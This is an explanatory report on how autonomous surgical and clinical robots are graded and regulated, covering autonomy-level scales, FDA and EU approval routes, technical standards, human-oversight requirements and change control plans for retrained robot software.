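# Governance of autonomous surgical and clinical robots: change control, human authority and the evidence gap

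## Which clinical robots act on their own, and how autonomy is graded

A clinical robot is a computer-controlled machine that positions, steers or works an instrument on a patient's body. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medical devices may be sold in the country, cleared its first surgical robot, a camera positioner named AESOP, in 1993 (Lee, Baker and colleagues, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, 2024). Most surgical robots since then move only when a surgeon moves them. A smaller group carries out a step of the procedure itself once a clinician has started it. Unlike hand-driven instruments, these robots raise the questions of who decides beforehand where the machine may cut, who watches while it cuts, and who is responsible for a bad result.

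Surgeons control Intuitive Surgical's widely used da Vinci system by hand from a console that shows the inside of the body in three dimensions. Mechanical arms at the bedside reproduce the surgeon's movements with small instruments. This is teleoperation, whether the console is in the same room or in another country. More than 60,000 surgeons have used da Vinci in over 12 million procedures, according to company figures cited in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026). The FDA describes a device of this type as "not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control (*Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, an FDA advice page for patients and doctors).

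With the TSolution One, Think Surgical's robot for knee and hip surgery, software plans the procedure around the patient's anatomy and the surgeon approves the plan. The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. Some dental robots work similarly in a procedure room. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, a 2026 review, describes implant robots that can reach the site in the mouth and prepare the bone along a planned path under the dentist's supervision.

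Examples from hospital wards are harder to find. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a talk by a deputy director of the FDA's office for surgical devices, lists automated vascular access, in which a machine places a needle or line in a blood vessel, and ventilators that adjust themselves to the patient's measurements. These ventilators belong in this discussion because they act on the patient when nobody is at the bedside, although they have no arm and many people would not call them robots. Because they can work unattended, Agler expects them to let staff care for more patients at once in a pandemic.

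Several bodies share the governance of these machines. The FDA authorises a device for stated uses and expects its maker to run adequate training, but it does not accredit surgeons' training and generally does not regulate how doctors practise. Hospitals check credentials and decide who may use a robot, and where. Specialty boards certify surgeons, while professional societies develop training and influence what counts as acceptable practice. After an injury, courts decide whether the surgeon, the hospital or the manufacturer is liable. In cancer surgery, for example, the FDA cleared robotic devices for hysterectomy and prostate removal based on 30 days' follow-up, and it has authorised none specifically for treating cancer. Surgeons still use them on cancer patients because doctors, not the device regulator, choose the operation for each patient.

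### The six levels

Engineers already had a scale of automation for road vehicles when Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed one for medicine. Their editorial came out of a discussion meeting and offered the scale as "one possible framework", though later writers have put much weight on it. The table below gives the 2017 definitions. Lee and colleagues later graded the devices listed at levels 2 and 3.

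| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | da Vinci |
| 1, robot assistance | The human keeps continuous control; the robot guides or restrains the movement | Dental robots that steady a handpiece in the dentist's hand |
| 2, task autonomy | The human starts a specific task; the robot performs it while the human monitors | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
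| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot generates a strategy; the human selects or approves it | TSolution One (bone milling), iSR'obot Mona Lisa (prostate biopsy), ARTAS iX (hair transplantation) |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | No FDA-cleared surgical robot in Lee and colleagues' count |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation with no human needed | None |

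At level 1, the surgeon controls the instrument continuously, though software may keep it out of a forbidden region. At level 2, the surgeon's control becomes discrete. In Yang and colleagues' example, the surgeon marks where a running suture should go, the robot sews it, and the surgeon steps in if something goes wrong. A level 2 machine needs the clinician to specify the details of the task, while a level 3 machine works them out, for instance from a scan, and presents them for approval.

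The editorial likens level 4 to a "robotic resident", a trainee who operates under a senior surgeon. Level 5 would be a robotic surgeon, possibly one that could do everything a general surgeon does, which the group considered science fiction in 2017. They also saw that the top of the scale would disrupt the division of labour between regulator and profession, because a machine that makes its own medical decisions is practising medicine as well as being a device. One solution they suggested was for the FDA to certify the design and the medical establishment to license the robot, much as it licenses a human surgeon.

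### How many cleared robots act on their own

Most later papers rely on a count by Lee and colleagues, who screened 37,981 records from the federal register of device identifiers and from FDA clearances between January 2015 and December 2023. They identified 49 distinct surgical robots, of which 42 (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2, three (6%) at level 3 and none higher.

Of the three level 3 robots, the biopsy robot and the hair-transplant robot first received clearance in 2011 and the bone-milling robot in 2015, so the limited recent growth in autonomy has come at level 2. Most of the autonomy that the group saw came from conventional feedback control. Only two of the 49 robots had machine-learning features on record with the FDA, and one of those two was at level 1. Makers advertised machine-learning features for three more robots, but the FDA summaries for those robots did not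 mention them.

Two choices in the method limit the finding of "nothing above level 3". The group excluded robots that deliver radiation or focused ultrasound because these need no incision. They also searched only the two routes by which moderate-risk devices reach the US market, not the approvals for high-risk devices, where a more autonomous machine might well appear. One researcher screened the records and assessed the reports, using manufacturers' websites as well as FDA documents. The overall pattern probably holds, since a split of 42 to seven leaves room for a few misjudgements, but the grade of any one machine is less certain.

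*FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, an account by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) of a meeting in December 2026, gives a newer total of more than 50 authorised robotic systems. That figure may not use Lee and colleagues' definition of a surgical robot, so its difference from the earlier count of 49 is weak evidence of growth. Authorisations have continued, though. Iversen (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson gets FDA nod for OTTAVA robotic surgical system*, reported one in July for a robot intended for gastric bypass, gallbladder removal and other abdominal operations. For the breakdown by autonomy level, Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) still used the 2024 count in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review published in August. They too knew of no level 4 or level 5 device in clinical use.

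### Why experts grade the same machine differently

Jacobs, a professor of surgery, rates surgery higher. In a June 2026 viewpoint on the American College of Surgeons website, Jacobs cites the 2017 scale and states that robot-assisted surgery "has reached Level 4", but names no machine at that level. The closest example in the piece is the robot that removed gallbladders by itself in a 2025 experiment on organs taken from pigs. The viewpoint is weak evidence about machines in hospitals, and it carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the author's and not necessarily the College's.

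Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, name specific machines, which makes their view harder to dismiss. They place at level 4 robotic bone milling, the lasers that cut and reshape the cornea to correct eyesight, and radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. Their reason is that "it is the machine and not the hand" that alters the tissue. They describe the pacemaker and the implanted defibrillator as level 5 "in all but name", because these devices detect and correct faulty heartbeats for years with no clinician involved.

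Sources disagree on how to grade the autonomy of bone milling. Gumbs and colleagues grade it 4, Lee and colleagues grade the TSolution One 3, and the dental review gives a 2 to implant robots that prepare bone by themselves from a preoperative plan. These are different products, but each cuts bone along a plan that a clinician has accepted, while the clinician watches.

Most of the spread in grades comes from mixing up planning and execution. Lee and colleagues break surgical work into four activities: generating the possible actions, selecting among them, executing the choice and monitoring it. A single scale relies on machines taking these over in a fixed order, with execution first, then drafting plans, then choosing between them. An eye laser does not fit this scale because it executes the whole sequence once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye, but chooses nothing.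 Graders will place it near the top if they look at execution and near the bottom if they look at planning. The lower grade seems better under the 2017 wording, because level 4 requires a robot that makes medical decisions. A laser running a surgeon's settings looks much more like level 2, which describes a specific task that a human has started.

The same split explains why AquaBeam is graded one level below the TSolution One. While either robot removes tissue, the surgeon watches and stands ready to stop it. The robots differ in the planning beforehand, when the TSolution One's software drafts a plan and AquaBeam's user completes a treatment map.

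Graders also disagree about how large a task a level of autonomy should cover. A pacemaker does one narrow job without human help, but level 5 in the 2017 editorial means an entire operation. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, divide clot removal after a stroke into getting into the blood vessel, steering to the arch of the aorta, steering on into the brain and removing the clot. They would automate the steering first, because it is the hardest part, and leave entry to local staff. Such a robot would be highly autonomous for half of the procedure but have no role at the start, so its grade would depend on how much of the procedure is counted. Lee and colleagues grade each robot on its highest capability, so CorPath GRX, which a clinician drives by joystick, earns level 2 for a set of automated movements.

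Sources disagree even on what counts as level 0. The 2017 editorial puts teleoperated robots there, and *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*, a 2024 review, puts da Vinci-type surgery there too. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for operations without a robot and count teleoperation as level 1, as do Gumbs and colleagues. Under the editorial's original wording, many of the 42 robots behind the 86% figure would therefore drop to level 0.

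This matters mainly when someone bases a rule on the level. Suppose a regulator required patient trials for every robot at level 3 and above. Under Lee and colleagues' grades, the rule would cover the robot that harvests hair follicles but not the one that cuts away prostate tissue with a waterjet. It would also treat the waterjet robot the same as the Senhance system, which is graded level 2 and whose automation includes steering a camera. Lee and colleagues want standards and practice rules for each level, but they acknowledge that risk is "ultimately procedure-specific" and that levels do not fully capture it. Yang and colleagues made a similar point in 2017, noting that level 3 means something different for a robot that helps at home than for a surgical robot.

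The FDA has not committed to numbered autonomy levels. Agler presented autonomy as a continuum from full human control to full autonomy, with examples along it, and warned manufacturers that adding an autonomous function can move a device into a higher risk class. An FDA discussion paper on medical devices built on generative AI puts autonomy on one axis and the harm from a wrong output on another, as Applied Clinical Trials reported in *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Researchers have proposed replacing the single grade with fuller, multi-part schemes. The argument for keeping a single level is that a surgical team can quickly see from it how much of the work is theirs, and a rough answer may be enough for that.

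### Bounded action, human authority and standards-grade evidence

Rules for these robots need more detail than a level of autonomy provides. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of human factors and training in robotic surgery, argues for describing automation by function as well as level. For each automated function, it lists what should be declared: the operating domain, required conditions, uncertainty, failure modes, handover plan, override rights and accountable supervisor.

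Under the rule of bounded action, a robot acts only within a task, place and range of motion and force that people have set beforehand. Outside those limits, it stops or hands back control. A bone-milling robot, for example, would cut only within a defined volume of a particular bone, and would stop if the leg shifted so that the plan no longer matched the anatomy.

The human authority rule requires an identified clinician to set the goal, approve the high-risk steps, be able to override the robot and answer for the result. Present practice mostly follows this rule. According to *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots working alongside clinicians, surgeons keep primary authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover. Lee and colleagues observe that current level 2 and level 3 robots limit risk by requiring the surgeon to review and choose what the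 robot will do, but they doubt this will be enough for robots with more autonomy.

A device can be limited to a narrow set of actions without being under a clinician's authority, and vice versa. A pacemaker can take only a few actions, but no clinician approves each one. A surgeon has authority over a teleoperated arm throughout, but the arm will still move into the wrong tissue if the surgeon guides it there.

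Standards-grade evidence is strong and comparable enough to set a pass-or-fail requirement in a technical standard or a regulator's decision. Lee and colleagues found clinical testing data for only 19 of their 49 robots, including all three at level 3, and having some data does not by itself meet this standard. For example, to require that a milling robot stop within a given distance once the bone moves, a regulator would need measurements taken in the same way on several machines, and some reason to think that exceeding that distance harms patients.

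## What regulators and technical standards require before use

Manufacturers, not regulators, set most of the numerical limits on what a medical robot may do. Before selling a robot in the United States or the European Union, a company has to state what it is for, work out how it could harm someone, set limits on properties such as accuracy and force, and produce evidence that the robot stays within them. The amount of evidence required depends mainly on the device's risk class and, in the United States, on whether a similar device is already on sale. A robot's autonomy affects these requirements mostly through its effect on the risk class.

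### The US routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. General controls, such as the duty to report injuries, apply to all of them. Class II devices, which pose moderate risk, must also meet special controls. The FDA writes each set of special controls for a specific type of device, and they may require a particular test or a warning on the label. Class III is for high-risk devices.

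Most class II devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer compares the new device with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market. The manufacturer must show that the two have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA then clears it. The manufacturer does not have to prove separately that the device benefits patients. In an older article on electrosurgical tools, RAPS wrote that this route "requires minimal, if any, human testing".

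In November 2023, for example, Intuitive received clearance for a feature of its da Vinci SP robot that lets the surgeon adjust the depth of the point around which an instrument arm pivots. According to a summary by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the company submitted no clinical data and relied on software verification and validation, a usability evaluation, and durability tests. That evidence seems proportionate for a small change to a machine that a surgeon moves by hand.

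Comparison with a predicate is more contentious when the use is new. In December 2025 the FDA cleared the da Vinci SP for nipple-sparing mastectomy, an operation that removes breast tissue but leaves the nipple. A *Citizen Petition* (2026) asked the agency to withdraw that use until there are long-term data on cancer outcomes and data showing that the robotic operation is no worse than the alternative. It also asks the FDA to restore safety communications from 2019 and 2021 and to review the clearance internally. The petition presents one side's case and concerns a hand-driven robot, but the lack of long-term evidence would also be a problem for an autonomous one, because bench tests can show that a robot performs as well as its predicate without showing how patients fare five years later.

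De Novo is the route for a moderate-risk device with no predicate. The manufacturer asks the FDA to create a new device type, and if the agency agrees that special controls can manage the risk, it writes a regulation containing them. Later manufacturers can use the first device as their predicate but must meet the same special controls, so the first applicant's evidence influences what they have to show. The MIRA, a miniature robot that surgeons use to remove part of the colon, took this route. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* lists clinical performance testing and a mandatory training programme for users and hospitals among the special controls. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the agency's public log, recorded the classification of a more recent type in September, a "cooperative powered surgical assist device" for ear, nose and throat surgery.

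Premarket approval (PMA) is the full route for class III devices. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate, usually with evidence that includes clinical studies. A narrow exemption covers devices that would serve fewer than 8,000 US patients a year. For these, the manufacturer has to show only that the probable benefit outweighs the risk, as Agler explained in the August 2026 talk.

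### What changes when a robot acts on its own

The higher risk class that Agler warned manufacturers about can mean full approval: "what was a Class II device may require PMA". The 510(k) test explains why. Suppose a company sells an arm that a surgeon steers, then adds software that lets it place stitches unaided. The obvious predicate is the older arm, but the new function raises new questions, such as whether the software can recognise a blood vessel or how quickly a surgeon can intervene. If the FDA regards these as different questions of safety, the comparison fails. The company must then either persuade the agency that special controls are enough, which leads to De Novo, or go through full approval.

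The "may" in that warning matters because one of Agler's own examples, Moon Surgical's Maestro, has a 510(k) number. Maestro uses machine learning to follow a surgical instrument in the video image and moves the camera by itself to keep the instrument centred. The three level 3 robots that Lee and colleagues counted also reached the market by the moderate-risk routes. So the FDA has not treated autonomy alone as a reason to require full approval, and it has not published a level of autonomy at which it would.

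Agler lists ways to reduce the risks that autonomy adds: bench, animal and patient testing, tests of precision and accuracy, validation of the algorithm, and human factors testing, in which typical users try the device in realistic conditions. Agler does not say what results would be good enough. A company learns what the FDA expects of its device largely by asking. It can request written feedback before it applies, which the agency aims to give within 70 days. Agler encourages companies to ask early because learning of a requirement late could force a redesign.

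Software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a device if it meets four conditions. Two of these are that it does not process medical images or signals from the body, and that the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that plans a bone cut from a scan fails the condition on images, so the FDA regulates a milling robot's planning software whether or not that software moves the robot.

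The FDA's final guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), covers one family of autonomous machines, those that measure something in the patient's body and adjust treatment in response, such as self-adjusting ventilators. RAPS reported that the earlier draft covered hazards to the patient and from the device, safety features, the user interface, laboratory and human factors testing, and labelling. When the FDA announced that draft, it warned that "reducing clinician involvement can incur new types of hazards". The guidance is non-binding and only partly fits surgery, because a surgical robot cannot put back tissue it has removed, while a ventilator can often correct a poor setting on the next breath.

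SAGES, a US society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argued in a September 2025 white paper that the device classes are out of date because regulators designed them for devices with fixed functions, while newer instruments combine hardware with AI software. This is a fair description of the history, but the FDA can use De Novo to write new controls without new classes. Software that keeps changing after authorisation is a harder problem, and the FDA now accepts predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to address it.

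### The FDA's draft guidance on surgical robots

The FDA published its draft guidance on premarket submissions for robotically assisted surgical devices on 24 September 2026. It appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on such robots, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). The agency had already circulated a discussion paper, *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), before a workshop that year. The paper described the devices as letting a surgeon control and move instruments through small incisions.

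The FDA's 2026 draft guidance applies to teleoperated, software-controlled systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots, robots that steer catheters through blood vessels, and remote teleoperation, which the FDA defines as using a console outside the operating room where the patient lies. Even a console in the next room would count as remote. The agency adds that some of its recommendations may be relevant to the excluded systems.

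Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, lists what the 50 pages cover. Several of the topics would matter at least as much for an autonomous robot:

- **Stability and latency.** Latency is the delay between the surgeon's movement and the instrument's. In an autonomous robot, the equivalent is the delay between a change in the tissue and the machine's response, or between the surgeon's stop command and an actual halt.
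- **Motion and position control.** A manufacturer has to show that the instrument goes where the system directs it. For a teleoperated arm, the surgeon can see and correct a small error. A robot following a plan needs some other way to detect it.
- **Software, wireless links and cybersecurity.** A fault or an intruder could move an instrument, whoever is nominally in charge.
- **Clinical data.** This is where a manufacturer would learn when bench and animal tests are not enough.
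- **Labelling and training.** These set out what the device is for and what its users must know before operating it.

The draft also has criteria for visualisation and sterilisation. Its recommendations are not binding, even for the robots it covers, so a company may satisfy the law in another way. The FDA can also change the text before it is final.

The draft excludes autonomous systems, but some robots are hard to classify. A surgeon supervises a robot that cuts bone along an approved plan, which resembles the draft's "supervision", but nobody teleoperates the robot while it cuts. Maestro is even harder to classify, because the surgeon controls the operation while the software moves the camera. The sensible reading is that the draft applies to the functions a surgeon drives, and the manufacturer agrees separate tests with the FDA for the rest. The tests that matter most for autonomy would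 still be decided in private discussions between each company and the agency.

RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, bring the draft into line with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and the evaluation of simulations. The answer on simulations matters well beyond teleoperation. If the agency accepts simulated operations as evidence, a manufacturer could test an autonomous function in thousands of rare situations that it could never stage in animals, though the simulated tissue would have to behave enough like real tissue. The case for limiting cybersecurity requirements looks weaker for a machine that can move on its own, because nobody has a hand on the controls to counter a false command.

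In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI and surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Funding is moving faster than the rules. In August, the US health research agency ARPA-H announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous robots, including ones that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels, which the draft excludes on two separate grounds.

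### The December 2026 workshop

The FDA took up the excluded systems at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. The agency's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others to describe their experience with such robots, to help it weigh benefits against risks. Medmarc reported beforehand that the programme included terminology, technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy. With terminology still under discussion, the FDA is some way from setting the thresholds these robots must meet.

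RAPS reported from the meeting that developments in several fields have accelerated the autonomous capabilities of medical robots. The discussion covered both the safety and the promise of these capabilities. The workshop created no obligations, and the opinions voiced there are evidence of what people in the field think, not of how robots perform. Until the FDA issues further rules or guidance, a company with an autonomous surgical robot has to work from general device law, the guidance on closed-loop control where it applies, and the agency's answers to its questions.

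Under Executive Order 14434, US federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (AI). Readers looking for these documents will find both terms on FDA pages during the transition. Camera-tracking software that was called AI in the summer of 2026, for example, was called SI in the autumn. The new term does not indicate how capable a device is.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

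Most robots on the market do not use generative AI, which produces text, images or plans in response to open-ended inputs. A future surgical robot might use it to interpret a scene or decide on the next step, so the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices is relevant, although it is not about surgery.

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices has less force than draft guidance. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA paper proposes no policy change and does not address whether its ideas fit the agency's existing legal powers. It lists 26 questions for public comment, and the comment period closed on 19 October.

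Its main idea is the grid of autonomy against harm from the previous section. The autonomy axis runs from information that does not direct action, to information that does, to supervised action, and finally to fully autonomous action. The harm axis runs from limited to severe. The FDA would expect more evidence the higher a function sits on the grid, whether or not the device contains a language model. A program that drafts a summary of an operation would sit low on both axes. A robot that cuts near an artery under a surgeon's supervision would sit one step below the top of the autonomy axis and at the top of the harm axis. Unlike the six autonomy levels, the grid would distinguish this robot from an equally autonomous one that moves a camera.

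According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asks whether "agentic" systems, which carry out a series of steps towards a goal, need extra evaluation or oversight because they act autonomously, use other software tools and receive less human review. In surgery they probably do, because errors accumulate. If a robot performs ten steps and gets each right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all ten without an error only about 90% of the time. Approving the plan at the start does little to prevent errors that arise during the procedure.

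Testing is also difficult. Regulators usually judge software by trying a representative sample of inputs and checking the outputs. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the discussion paper, in which the agency accepts that the range of inputs and outputs for generative AI may be too large for this to be practical. Hard limits on a robot's motion and force would make its outputs easier to test, since a tester can check a small set of permitted movements much more thoroughly than an open-ended one, but they would not reduce the variety of bodies and situations the robot encounters.

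A robot company may also buy its model from another firm. The FDA is considering a voluntary scheme under which the developer of a general-purpose model could give the agency confidential information to use when reviewing devices that contain the model. According to Applied Clinical Trials, filing this information would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device company would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness, including for the model, even though it may never have seen how the model works.

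### The European Union

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 governs all medical robots, and the AI Act of 2024 adds duties for those that contain AI. Independent organisations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency like the FDA, assess all but the lowest-risk products. National authorities designate these bodies, and the manufacturer hires one to audit its quality system and examine its technical file. The manufacturer then applies the CE mark and may sell the product throughout the EU.

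The Medical Device Regulation has four main classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), and a powered surgical robot will usually belong in IIa or IIb. However, Rule 22 comes close to making autonomy itself a reason for the highest class. It puts a treatment device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device", and gives closed-loop systems as an example. A ventilator that measures the patient and adjusts its own settings fits that description well, but a mill that follows a plan approved by a surgeon does not obviously fit it. A robot that examined tissue during the operation and chose what to remove probably would, and its manufacturer would then normally have to run a clinical investigation.

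The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk when the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment, as devices in class IIa and above do. The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. To avoid parallel procedures, the Act lets the notified body check compliance with these duties as part of the medical device assessment, using a single technical file.

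Article 14, on human oversight, requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and setting. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine does even when it is wrong. They must also be able to disregard or override the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar control. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

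For a surgical robot, the hard part is stopping in "a safe state." Freezing in place may be safe for a camera but not for a needle halfway through a vessel wall, so the designer has to decide what the robot should do when halted at every stage of the procedure. Article 14 does not set a maximum time for a stop or a minimum rate at which supervisors must catch errors. A manufacturer could therefore comply on paper with a stop button that a surgeon rarely reaches in time, unless the notified body asks for proof that real users can reach it in time.

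The Act may also not cover many of the robots that Article 14 seems best suited to. Under its definition, an AI system must infer from its inputs how to produce an output, and the recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. Few of the surgical robots counted by Lee and colleagues had recorded machine-learning features. A bone mill under conventional control could remove tissue by itself and still fall outside Article 14, although the Medical Device Regulation would require its manufacturer to control the same risks.

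The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. For AI in products such as medical devices, the 2026 amendments delayed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Robots already on the market on that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly, leaving the Commission to introduce similar requirements through medical device law.

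### What the technical standards measure

US and EU laws state goals, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. Using a standard is generally voluntary, but it makes approval easier because the FDA keeps a list of standards it recognises, and the EU presumes that a device built to an officially listed standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish most of the standards that matter for robots.

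| Standard | What it covers | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1 | Electrical and mechanical safety of medical equipment | The standard, for hazards such as leakage current; the maker, for clinical performance |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Extra safety and performance requirements for surgical robots | Mostly the maker, for the robot's motion |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | How to describe and assess a degree of autonomy | Nobody; it is guidance |
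| ISO 14971 | Risk management for all medical devices | The maker |
| IEC 62366-1 | Designing and testing a device for its users | The maker |
| ASTM F2554 | How to measure the positional accuracy of computer-assisted surgical systems | Nobody; it gives a method |

The firmest numerical limits are for electrical safety. IEC 60601-1 allows no more than 10 microamperes to leak into the patient in normal use through a part designed for direct contact with the heart, and a laboratory can test any machine against that limit. By contrast, the standard defines "essential performance" as a clinical function whose loss or degradation beyond limits "specified by the manufacturer" creates an unacceptable risk. The standard for surgical robots, IEC 80601-2-77, builds on this definition. It covers hazards such as unintended arm movement but sets no general figure for how accurately a robot must cut or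 how soon it must stop.

ISO 14971 sets out the procedure for choosing such figures. With the bone mill from the previous section, one hazard is that the patient's leg might shift during cutting. The manufacturer identifies the hazard, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with its own written criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, it adds a control, such as a tracker on the bone that halts the cutter, and checks that the control works and creates no new hazard. It then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps collecting information after the robot is on sale. Two companies could follow the standard correctly and still set different limits, so one might require the cutter to stop once the bone has moved one millimetre and the other might choose three.

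MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* lists the steps that the usability standard IEC 62366-1 involves for a surgical robot: describing the users and situations, analysing what could go wrong in each, testing early versions of the interface, and validating the final one with representative users. Those users include the bedside assistant and the circulating nurse as well as the surgeon. These tests could produce useful evidence about whether people can stop a robot in time, if the manufacturer includes that task and makes the failure realistic.

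IEC TR 60601-4-1 is the document most directly about autonomy, but it is also the least binding. As a technical report, it offers guidance and contains no requirements. It divides a task into much the same four activities as Lee and colleagues did, and helps a manufacturer work out how the machine and the human share each one. The manufacturer can then use the result in its risk analysis.

Manufacturers can reasonably set their own limits, because a one-millimetre error matters far more in the brain stem than in a hip. A single limit for all robots would either permit dangerous machines or ban useful ones. However, hospitals and regulators cannot easily compare two robots, since each may have passed a different test. Common measurement methods would partly solve this without fixing any limit. ASTM F2554 already provides one for positional accuracy, but it helps little with failures specific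 to autonomy, such as a robot moving precisely to the wrong place.

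## How changes to an authorised robot are controlled

Regulators authorise the version of a robot that the manufacturer tested. Afterwards the manufacturer may correct faults, add instruments or retrain the software on new data, and each change can make the original test results less predictive of how the robot will behave. A robot can also perform differently when nobody has altered it, for example after a move to a hospital with different cameras or instruments, or sicker patients.

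The effects of retraining are especially hard to predict. An engineer who lowers a force limit knows which behaviour will change, but retraining a neural network adjusts many internal values at once, so a model that recognises instruments better on average may become worse at recognising one of them. The consequences are also more serious in an autonomous machine. Agler lists the risk that such a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it.

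### The ordinary US rule

A manufacturer with a 510(k) clearance needs a new one if it makes a major change to the device's intended use, or any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Examples in the regulation include significant changes in design, material, energy source and manufacturing process. The word "could" sets a low threshold, and improvements count as well as harms. Retraining intended to make a robot much more accurate can therefore need a submission even if every test shows that it worked. The rule for fully approved, high-risk devices is broader and covers most changes that affect safety or effectiveness at all.

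The manufacturer initially decides whether a change needs a submission to the FDA. If it concludes that none is needed, it reviews, approves and records the change within its own quality system, without a prior FDA check. The agency's guidance on software changes generally lets a company restore a device to its cleared specification or fix a security vulnerability this way. Companies can therefore usually fix plain bugs quickly, and the submission requirement mostly slows down improvements, which are normally the purpose of retraining.

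### What a predetermined change control plan contains

Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in December 2022. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer may then make the listed changes without a new submission as long as it follows the plan. The FDA explained its expectations for devices that use AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the current version as covering the contents of a plan, its review, labelling, and the changes that still need a submission.

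A plan has three parts. The first, the description of modifications, lists each intended change and how the device should perform afterwards. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description should also state how often updates are expected, whether software or people will implement them, and whether every robot will receive the same update or each hospital its own.

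The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data collection, retraining, performance tests and their pass marks, and the release of the update to users. The manufacturer has to produce the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps it in its own files.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. According to the law firm Sidley (2023), the FDA's draft guidance showed that the agency wanted the assessment to cover how one modification affects another and the combined effect of making them all.

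By law, changes made under a plan must preserve the device's intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA also expects most changes to the indications for use (the stated conditions and patients) to stay outside the plan, because their safety would be hard for it to judge in advance. It is willing to consider software that updates itself, but suggests that the manufacturer limit how far these updates can go.

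A company that departs from its plan loses the exemption. If it makes a significant change that the plan does not list, or tests a listed change differently from how the plan specifies, it will probably need a new submission. Selling the altered device without one can be illegal, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. The company generally needs a submission to change the plan itself, too.

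This guidance concerns AI, but the 2022 law does not limit PCCPs to AI devices. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* notes that a separate draft from August 2024 applies PCCPs to devices without AI. That could matter for bone mills and other robots under conventional control.

### The plan for Moon Surgical's Maestro

Agler's example of autonomous camera movement is ScoPilot, an optional camera-following feature for Maestro that the FDA cleared in March 2025 (K242323). The clearance did not include a PCCP. Moon Surgical's summary describes the algorithm that identifies instrument tips as "fixed and static" once developed. Under that clearance alone, the company would have needed a new 510(k) for any retraining that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

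The plan came three months later, in the FDA's June 2025 clearance, K250984. It covers two changes to ScoPilot:

- The company may retrain the model on new data so that it detects the types of instrument it already knows more accurately, including more brands of them.
- It may teach the model to recognise cautery hooks, which are hooked instruments that cut or seal tissue with heat.

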